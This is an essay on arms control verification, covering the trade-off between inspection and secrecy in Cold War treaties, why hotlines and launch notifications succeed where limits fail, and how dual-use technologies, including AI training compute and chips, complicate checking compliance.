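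Relative gains offer a stronger rival explanation. Governments could count battleships and fix a ratio between fleets, but they had no obvious way to compare a French conscript with a German civilian pilot. The features that made ships easy to monitor also made it easy to set a fair ratio, so the interwar record cannot show whether monitoring or fairness mattered more. The British papers do show that officials were considering the trade-off when they opposed inspections.

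### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In a 1951 study of a proposed census of each side's armed forces, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but disclose more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed society.

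The Soviet Union usually refused inspections on its own territory but accepted them in Antarctica under the 1959 treaty. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that Moscow objected to exposing its secrets rather than to inspection itself.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, subject to inspection. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also privately disliked them, because Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads and of the devices meant to help the warheads get past defences. But the officials saw no way to judge Soviet compliance without inspectors.

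The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced an agreement on similar weapons in 1972. The United States had dropped its demand for inspectors because it now thought that satellites could verify compliance. The negotiators also limited launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could see missile silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves.

The comparison is imperfect. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so the change after 1964 was an improvement in existing technology. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers. By 1972 it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States, which was no longer building any. Relative gains and the ease of complying could therefore explain much of the change in both governments' attitudes, but they don't explain why the negotiators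 switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers. That switch is the best evidence in this case for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it matched the limit to what satellites could detect.

### The two rounds of INF talks

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the intermediate-range missiles that both sides began negotiating over in the early 1980s. These missiles were smaller than those in silos and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site that might be connected with the missiles.

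The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, believing that inspectors would study its other weapons too. The talks broke off in 1983. As an agreement neared later in the decade, American officials realised that they would have to accept the same inspections at home, where Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics within the government called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

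In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators found a narrower method of verification. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The first stages looked the same, but the second stages had different dimensions. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister. The sensor could show whether a missile was banned without revealing other details of its design.

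The final treaty also allowed short-notice visits to declared sites, but it did not let inspectors go wherever they wanted. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations. They accepted this because the inspections would catch enough violations while exposing fewer American secrets than unrestricted inspections would.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the risk. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, told the Politburo that inspections of conventional forces would expose the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe and let foreigners "see all that shame." The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without changing the military balance, and might give Gorbachev more control over the army. At one stage the Soviet Union offered to let inspectors inside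 the missile factories, which was more access than the United States wanted.

The X-ray sensor is strong evidence for the theory, because it reduced what inspectors would learn and officials on both sides cared about that. The change in Soviet opinion is harder to interpret, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty and so had a reason to play down his generals' objections. If a government calls the risk small after it has decided to sign, its statements do not show that the smaller risk led it to sign. Vaynman argues that political change made each side less certain the other would cheat. That may also explain the timing, and it is compatible with the theory.

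### Who decides how much verification is enough?

In the model, the payoffs determine how much detection is necessary. Real governments have to persuade a legislature whose members may disagree about that level. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (1999) studied nuclear test ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. She argues that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debates in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Supporters of a treaty had to build coalitions among people with conflicting interests and ideas. She also found that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification, or what kind, was appropriate.

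Party politics may affect what counts as adequate verification. In *Wellen and Ford*, a published exchange on arms control verification, Ford says that American conservatives tend to trust an adversary's good faith less than liberals do and so worry more about verification. If he is right, a change in the Senate majority could change whether the same inspections are considered adequate.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes are so difficult only because the inspections that verify compliance also expose secrets. If inspections exposed no secrets, each government could accept whatever level of inspection the other side's hawks demanded.

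In the table, if each unit of extra detection shifts 0.25 of conflict value to A, detection of 0.84 is enough to deter B, and B can safely allow up to 0.92. If A's legislature insists on 0.95, domestic politics can block a deal that the trade-off alone would have allowed. B could safely accept 0.95 if inspectors learned nothing beyond whether B was complying.

The test ban talks of the early 1960s partly support Gallagher. The United States wanted inspectors to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspections as espionage. By early 1963 Moscow was offering up to three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Four more visits would probably not have exposed many more secrets, but President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

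Governments have also proposed inspections for show. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse. The failure of such a proposal shows little about which inspections the two sides could have accepted.

### The choice of cases and the cost of monitoring

Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War because they differ widely in period, weapons and type of government. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all or even most of that spending. Some rivals never negotiated, so there is no record of what would have prevented an agreement. Others may want a weapon too much to give it up on any terms. New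 Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* interprets North Korea's refusal to disarm this way.

They also write that the trade-off played a role in almost every superpower negotiation from the start of the Cold War. SIPRI's *Verification* describes the first major disarmament dispute differently. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the two sides argued mainly about how control measures should relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and much less about how many inspections were needed. Records of internal Soviet discussions are also much harder to obtain than American ones.

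Evidence from other negotiations suggests that the concern about exposing secrets extended beyond the selected cases. In 1984 the US Defense Department supported unimpeded inspections of government sites under a proposed chemical weapons treaty. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviets could then demand entry to unrelated secret facilities. After the discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the United States passed up the chance to strengthen inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

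The model also treats the financial cost of monitoring as negligible. Coe and Vaynman accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal but suspect that this is rare. The assumption is reasonable for missiles and warships, because inspectors are cheap compared with the weapons.

In the worked example, though, there is little room for inspection costs. Suppose inspectors expose no secrets but their total cost is 0.1, a tenth of what the two states save by avoiding conflict. That leaves less to reward B, so the probability of detection has to reach 0.92 instead of 0.81. If the cost is above 0.16, even certain detection cannot sustain a deal. Cost could therefore matter for a capability that is spread over very many sites, or one that saves little money when states give it up.

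### Three ways to ease the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state was complying. In principle this would remove the trade-off, because the rival would learn nothing else. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report violations honestly and keep everything else secret. American intelligence work inside UNSCOM gives governments good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep those secrets.

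An international body may also have powers that its members hesitate to use. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can request a challenge inspection of another member they suspect of cheating. None had done so by May 2018, according to NDU Press (2018), which attributed this to the onerous constraints on such requests.

Better unilateral monitoring is another remedy. It can make inspectors unnecessary, as satellites did for SALT I, and it can help even when states still need inspectors. At a rate of 0.5, no deal was possible in the worked example when unilateral detection was 0.3. If satellites raised it to 0.6, inspectors would have to add much less. Detection would need to reach 0.83, and B could safely allow up to 0.91, so an open deal would become possible. But weapons also change, and soon after satellites had made silos easy to count, both superpowers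 were building mobile missiles, which are harder to track.

The remaining remedy is a more open society. Foreign governments can learn a great deal about a country with a free press and public budgets without sending inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman expect open states to find it easier to limit arms with each other. This is little help to an open state facing a closed one. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it asked for inspections that the Soviet Union had good reason to resist. A government that depends on secrecy to stay in power is also unlikely to give it up for an arms treaty.

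## Why hotlines and notifications succeed where limits fail

In the spring of 1988, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva were negotiating START, the treaty to cut strategic nuclear forces. Both sides also wanted advance notice of missile tests, and their draft clauses were very similar. In mid-May, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States proposed taking this clause out of the treaty and agreeing on it at once. The two foreign ministers signed it on 31 May. START was not ready until July 1991.

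The same governments were negotiating both agreements at the same time, so the state of their relations cannot explain the difference. The contrast is sharper than usual, though, because the diplomats picked a clause on which they already nearly agreed. A similar clause in SALT II had stayed inside the treaty and never took effect. Alberque and colleagues report that President Carter withdrew the whole treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

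### Six agreements compared

Each of the four obstacles raises a question about a proposed agreement: whether it shifts the balance between the rivals, whether either side could gain by secretly violating it, how much trust it needs, and what checking compliance would reveal.

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for encounters between American and Soviet crews and forbade them to aim guns at each other's ships or shine searchlights at the bridge. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area.

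Thirty-five states in Europe and North America agreed at Stockholm in 1986 to announce exercises of 13,000 or more troops 42 days ahead, invite observers to the larger ones, and accept up to three inspections a year. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights, followed in 1992. New START is the example of a weapons ceiling here.

| Agreement | Does it shift the balance? | Does secret violation pay? | How much trust does it need? | What does checking reveal? |
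| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline, 1963 | No | There is nothing to hide, though either side can lie over the line | Very little | Only whether the line works |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Barely | No, because the victim is close enough to see | Little | Nothing new, because the ships are already in view |
| Launch notification, 1988 | No | Rarely, because satellites and radar detect launches | Little | When and where to watch a test |
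| Stockholm measures, 1986 | Only against a state planning a surprise attack | Mainly for such a state | Some | How ready and well organised the troops are |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Somewhat, in favour of states with poor satellites | Hardly, because everyone notices a refused flight | Some | Whatever a camera can see along the route |
| Weapons ceiling, 2010 | Yes, if forces or plans are unequal | Yes, if extra weapons are hard to find | A lot, unless detection and response are quick | Details of missiles, bases and warheads |

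The Stockholm talks ran into difficulty over what inspectors would see, and the Politburo had to overrule Marshal Akhromeyev's objections. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

Launch notices also reveal a little, because a country that knows when a missile will fly can send ships and aircraft to watch. Alberque and colleagues suggest this may be one reason China has avoided a launch-notification agreement with the United States. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, expected such notices to add little, because each country already has, or is developing, its own means of watching tests.

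### Agreements that neither side gains by breaking

Many communication measures are coordination problems, in which each side does best by playing its part as long as the other does too. Suppose two rivals can each staff their end of a hotline or leave it empty, with these invented payoffs:

| | Rival staffs its end | Rival leaves it empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State staffs its end | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
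| State leaves it empty | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival staffs its end, the state gets 4 by doing the same and 0 by staying away. Staying away brings no gain like the 5 that a lone cheater gets in the prisoner's dilemma, so neither side needs to threaten punishment. The line can still fail if each expects the other not to answer. If *p* is the chance that the rival answers, staffing the line is worthwhile when 4*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 0, so *p* must be at least 20%. In the earlier model of distrust, a cooperative state had to be about 86% sure of its rival before it would hold back from arming.

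During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final concession over Moscow radio to save time. The hotline later provided a faster channel. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship.

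A leader can also lie over a hotline. When Carter protested about the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Those troops had just killed the head of that government. Carter didn't believe the reply, and the exchange left the United States no worse off.

Encounters at sea were a harder problem, because a captain could gain something by misbehaving. Soviet ships disrupted American exercises and "shouldered" other vessels aside, and American crews sometimes did the same. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low over the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. These encounters resembled a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each side could almost always detect defection, since a crew knows immediately when another ship has harassed it.

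The crews lacked a common rule about what counted as harassment and somewhere to take complaints. The 1972 agreement provided both, along with special signals and a yearly meeting. The talks took less than seven months. Alberque and colleagues think the agreement has lasted partly because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which shields it from politics.

Some kinds of warning do affect the balance between rivals. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers requiring the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last. But if the country in the lead expected a lasting and decisive advantage, it would have good reason to keep its training runs secret.

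### What a crisis changes

Rival states have often agreed to communicate soon after a crisis. American and Soviet proposals for a direct line had been pending in United Nations bodies since 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments moved to private talks and agreed on the hotline in June 1963. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, find that the crises of 1983 gave nuclear risk reduction similar momentum in Washington. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up the centres through which they now exchange launch notices.

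This list leaves out the crises that led to no agreement. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, but the two countries did not then sign anything like the 1972 agreement.

A crisis persuades leaders that having no agreement is more dangerous than they had thought, but it does not improve their satellites or reduce the secrets inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests how much this greater perceived danger matters. In the earlier example, conflict destroyed 1 of the 10 units at stake, and A needed an 81% chance of detecting a failed attempt to arm in order to deter B from cheating.

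Suppose a crisis convinces both sides that conflict would destroy 1.5 units, so each expects 0.25 less from it, whether or not B has armed. B now has more to lose if the deal collapses, so the detection rate needed to sustain a limit falls to about 45%. The crisis therefore makes a limit without inspectors possible if A's satellites and spies would detect 60% of attempts to arm, but not if they would detect only 30%.

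The effect may wear off. If both sides later return to their old estimate of the damage, 60% is no longer enough and B will be tempted to cheat. A hotline set up after the same crisis is safer, because neither side gains by breaking it even after the fear has passed.

The test ban talks of 1963 followed a similar course. The Cuban crisis gave both leaders more reason to want a ban, but underground tests were no easier to tell from earthquakes, and Moscow's offer of three inspections a year was still short of the seven Washington demanded. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had earlier told the Soviets that a number close to three would be enough. Daley adds that the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced an agreement.

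In July the negotiators left out underground tests and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in about ten days. It ended American, Soviet and British testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. It also stopped most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. But it barely restricted the weapons programmes, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

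### Limits that succeeded and channels that failed

Rival states have agreed to real limits in the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the naval treaties, SALT I and the INF Treaty, so at most, limits are harder to agree on than hotlines and notifications. Some measures that limited nothing have also failed.

President Eisenhower first proposed open skies in 1955, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a plan for spying. Moscow signed a version in 1992, after the Cold War, and it took effect ten years later. Russia then restricted the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and the United States responded with restrictions over Hawaii. American critics argued that Russia gained more from the flights because the United States already had better satellites.

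Unequal gains and exposed secrets helped break up the Open Skies Treaty, even though it did not limit weapons. The United States left in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share their aerial photographs with Washington, and left in December 2021 because their answers did not satisfy it.

The Stockholm measures and their successor, the Vienna Document, worked least well when states most needed them. By 2017 states had to invite observers to exercises of at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 for their Zapad exercise that year, though NATO governments thought the true number was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops massing on its border. Russia gave none and invaded later that month. A government planning an attack gains a great deal by hiding it, even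 if the agreement doesn't limit the size of its army.

Washington and Moscow also agreed in 2000 to build a centre where their officers would sit side by side and share early-warning data, but it never opened. The two sides argued over funding, taxes and legal liability, and the Bush administration gave priority to missile defence. Russia also refused to implement a related notification system while American missile defence work in Europe continued.

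Crisis lines can go unused or unanswered. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and did not use its hotlines to report it. It acknowledged the launch two days later at a press conference. The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but many attempts to use it have failed. Alberque and colleagues attribute this partly to the Communist Party's insistence on political control over direct contacts with the United States. In August 2022 China cut off all defence engagements, and it refused most high-level contact until the two presidents met in November 2023.

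China may also find some danger at sea useful. Alberque and colleagues argue that it deliberately raises the risk of incidents in disputed waters to keep American and allied forces away. If safe encounters are worth 1 to China but keeping American ships out is worth 2, rules that make American patrols safer leave it 1 worse off. China then no longer faces a coordination problem, because the rules would shift the balance toward the United States.

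Chinese officials give other reasons. They say that an agreement like the 1972 one between the United States and the Soviet Union would imply that China and the United States are adversaries too. Beijing also objects, in its 2025 white paper on arms control, that it is hypocritical to provoke crises while calling for less nuclear risk.

### What outlived New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its notices and inspections ended with it. Older agreements with separate legal bases did not.

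| Commitment | Position after 5 February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | No longer legally binding |
| New START inspections, data exchanges and notices | Ended |
| 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches (1988) | In force |
| 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year (1989) | In force |
| Incidents at Sea rules (1972) | In force |

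In March 2023 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow had halted all information exchanges under New START, including missile test warnings. The next day, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023), he said that Russia would still send test notices under the 1988 agreement. That June he told TASS and other reporters that both countries would keep sending them.

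The 1988 and 1989 agreements have no expiry date, and leaving the 1989 agreement requires 12 months' written notice (NonPro Archive, *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990). The US State Department wrote in April 2025 that both "remain in force independent of New START." Before New START expired, Ryabkov confirmed Russia's commitment to both, according to Interfax.

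There is less evidence about what the two governments have done since, because they keep most compliance information confidential. Neither side has accused the other of stopping launch notices, so Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices have continued. Russia's earlier conduct makes this plausible. In November 2024 it notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

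The ceiling was less certain to outlast the treaty. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries observe it for another year, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty lapsed, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did.

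No inspector had visited either country's bases under the treaty since 2020, so neither could easily check whether the other was complying. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, the State Department judged that Russia's deployed warheads "likely exceeded" the limits at the end of 2025, but was confident that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale.

Unequal shares were a large part of the American case against renewing New START. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage." He also wanted any new agreement to address China's growing arsenal.

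China has its own objection to unequal shares. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this gap as a reason China is less willing to accept limits. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. "It's a hard thing for me to do," he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

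Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers at the same summit. They could set up such a channel without agreeing on how many warheads each country deserves. Xi's published statement also left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which might mean that China is softening its position on limits.

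### Do easy agreements prevent accidents?

An effect is easiest to measure for the Incidents at Sea Agreement, because dangerous encounters were common enough to count. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in the mid-1980s that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the agreement gave crews new rules to report against, so counts from before and after 1972 may not be comparable. Better relations in the 1970s may also have made captains more careful.

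On the other hand, the Soviet navy was growing and sailing further from home, which should have produced more incidents. If encounters doubled while incidents halved, the risk per encounter would have fallen by three-quarters. Lehman's remark is therefore decent evidence that the agreement helped, but not of how much.

Some harassment continued. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. Rules for avoiding accidents did little to prevent a deliberate collision.

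The effect of launch notices on the risk of nuclear war is almost impossible to measure. Suppose the yearly chance that a false alarm causes a war is 1% without notices and 0.5% with them. The chance of avoiding such a war for the 38 years from 1988 to 2026 would then be 68% without notices and 83% with them. Peace was likely either way, so the absence of war is only weak evidence that the notices reduced the risk.

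A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

### Stepping stones or substitutes?

Acton and colleagues hope that modest, politically binding measures can lead to treaties. They suggest, for example, that Russia and the United States inspect a few of each other's empty warhead stores. Neither country would have to limit the shorter-range weapons that such stores can hold, but both would learn how to inspect the stores. They also recommend exchanging counts of sea-launched cruise missiles, because they see no practical way to limit those missiles in the next treaty.

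The 1980s give this argument some support. Soviet leaders agreed at Stockholm to inspections of military exercises, a year before they agreed in the INF Treaty to inspections of missile bases. The risk reduction centres later carried notices required by several arms treaties. But Gorbachev wanted better relations throughout this period and might have agreed to the missile inspections without first accepting inspections of exercises.

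Easy agreements are less useful for building trust. In Kydd's theory, a step reassures a rival only if a state that meant to exploit that rival would be unlikely to take it, and such a state has good reason to keep a hotline open. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cooperative, and that a cooperative rival would certainly answer the hotline while an exploitative one would answer 95% of the time. Years of answered calls might all reflect one settled policy and so count as a single signal, which would raise the estimate to just 31%. Easy agreements can therefore give officials practice and equipment for a later limit without making either government much more willing to sign one.

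Critics fear that governments will settle for the easy agreement. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, said of the Shenzhen summit that "we need more than diplomatic theater." The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the usual historical example. Once tests had moved underground and fallout had declined, the public lost much of its interest in a complete ban. Governments did not open one for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

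The partial ban is only partly to blame, because the dispute over inspections had already blocked a complete one. India and Pakistan are a similarly ambiguous case. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several crises, but have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. Nothing suggests they would have agreed to limits without the lists.

An easy agreement can replace a limit only if the limit was achievable. Limits were achievable in May 1988, and removing the notification clause from START did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from finishing the treaty three years later.

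## How civilian uses complicate checking, and what this means for AI

START limited long-range missiles, which by then looked quite different from the rockets that launch satellites. But many other military technologies closely resemble civilian ones. A net that clears debris from orbit could also catch a working satellite, and a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. A government that wants to limit such a technology has to find out how its rival is using it, and may have to restrict its own industry too.

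Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) compared 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms to see how civilian uses affect arms control. They argue that the effect depends on two properties of a technology, which they call distinguishability and integration.

### What monitors need to see, and what else they learn

Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It is high for warships, which have guns and armour that cargo ships lack. It is low for nuclear fuel plants, because the same machines can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. A state can break an agreement using a plant that looks civilian, so its rival needs more monitoring.

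Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but those at a drone factory may learn about the electronics in many other weapons and the trade secrets of a large civilian industry.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability means satellites and spies detect less cheating, and high integration means inspectors learn more information that would be useful in a conflict. The 24 technologies give 29 episodes because some changed over time.

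| | Narrow use | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to limits | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Limits with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Limits with intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Almost no limits |

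Nuclear technology shows that states can accept inspection of a technology with few uses, even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let international inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants because nobody could tell from outside whether the plants were making fuel for bombs. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear techniques, but did not mention any danger to the rest of their armed forces.

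Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between 1962 and 1971. In 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites but could not tell the space programme from the missile programme, since both used the same boosters and pads. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while the space launchers were bigger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change, more than better satellites, removed the civilian-use problem from SALT I. The two explanations are hard to separate because satellites improved in the same years, but the 1971 intelligence estimate referred to physical differences between the rockets.

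The sorting has weaknesses. Only two episodes fall into the most favourable group, and both come from superpower competition. In three of the sixteen episodes with easily recognised, widely used technology, victors imposed the limits on defeated countries. The five least favourable episodes include motor vehicles, which few governments can have wanted to limit in the first place.

### The anti-satellite talks

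The best evidence for the theory is that the United States and the Soviet Union tried to restrict anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without reaching an agreement.

Satellites were easy to classify in the 1960s, when they did a few specialised jobs. In the 1970s, crewed spaceflight in the United States and the Soviet Union turned to space stations, which required spacecraft to manoeuvre close together and dock. A craft that can get close enough to repair a satellite can also disable it. By then armies depended on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

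President Carter wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons that the United States could verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as a civilian vehicle. The Americans refused, but they could not find a way to prove that the shuttle would never attack a satellite. They also suspected that ordinary Soviet satellites might hide weapons.

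The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that checking compliance with a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible because spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Later in the decade, American officials still thought a ban would need inspections but would not accept that risk.

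Reagan's officials had other reasons to refuse. The United States was developing its own anti-satellite missile, and from 1983 it was planning missile defences in space that a ban might have restricted. The Carter talks are better evidence because his administration wanted an agreement. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stalled over the space shuttle. They also concluded the INF Treaty during the last round of talks.

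### Four different things called AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reasons. They think a rival could tell whether a system was military only by reading its code, and that states would not allow this because so many other weapons and products depend on similar code. They suggest rules about behaviour instead. One example, reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, is the unwritten understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions. But other states can respond to a violation of such rules only after the damage is done.

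Their data cannot test this forecast. They left out technologies that only support or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors. They explain that most of these would have fallen into the least favourable group and overstated the support for the theory, since states often had little reason to limit them. AI is mostly this kind of enabling technology, so the forecast extends the theory beyond the cases that support it.

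It also treats AI as a single thing. A treaty could limit software, deployed models, large training runs or chips, and these differ on both properties.

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Who uses it? | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI software | No | Almost every industry and armed service | Cyber weapons |
| Deployed models | Rarely | Almost every industry and armed service | Drones |
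| Large training runs | No, but they can find most sites large enough for one | A small number of firms and governments | Nuclear fuel production |
| AI chips | No, but they can count chips as they leave the factories | Many firms, mostly in large data centres | Nuclear material |

Software is the hardest to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that verification has relied on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell a banned missile from an allowed one by the neutrons it gave off. Researchers have no comparable measurement of whether an AI system is dangerous.

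Deployed models are not much easier to check. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models have about one terabyte of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they fit on a single hard drive. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think that even after five years of serious effort, states could check compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree.

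Large training runs need a lot of equipment, but the same data centre may serve a laboratory, a bank and an intelligence agency. Daley therefore ranks training runs as harder to check than missile silos, which are easy to recognise, but easier than biotechnology, where permitted and forbidden work look alike.

A ceiling on training compute can avoid part of this problem. If it applies to every large run, monitors need to know a run's size but not its purpose. But civilian developers then have to obey the ceiling too, which makes it much harder to accept.

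### Why proposals limit training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating it. Large runs use a lot of power in buildings that outsiders can find, governments can restrict the sale of chips, and monitors can count calculations. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages.

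*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI. Ideally a treaty would ban only dangerous AI, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. The European Union already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations to decide which developers have extra duties, and it relies on the developers' own figures.

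Proposed treaties differ on how much compute to allow in AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, and four of them would make training illegal above a specific limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest.

The choice determines the size of the smallest hidden cluster that monitors must be able to find. Suppose each chip is an Nvidia H100, a common unit in this research, and does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice.

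| Chips in the hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 792 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

As with nuclear warheads, a stricter limit makes a smaller violation worthwhile. A violator that wanted results within a year would need about 80,000 chips under the highest ceiling but about 80 under the lowest.

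### Counting the chips

A chip inventory would record each AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard, showing how much computing power a country has declared and so how large a run it could carry out. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Ansari thinks governments could set up registries soon and can already use customs data to look for smuggling.

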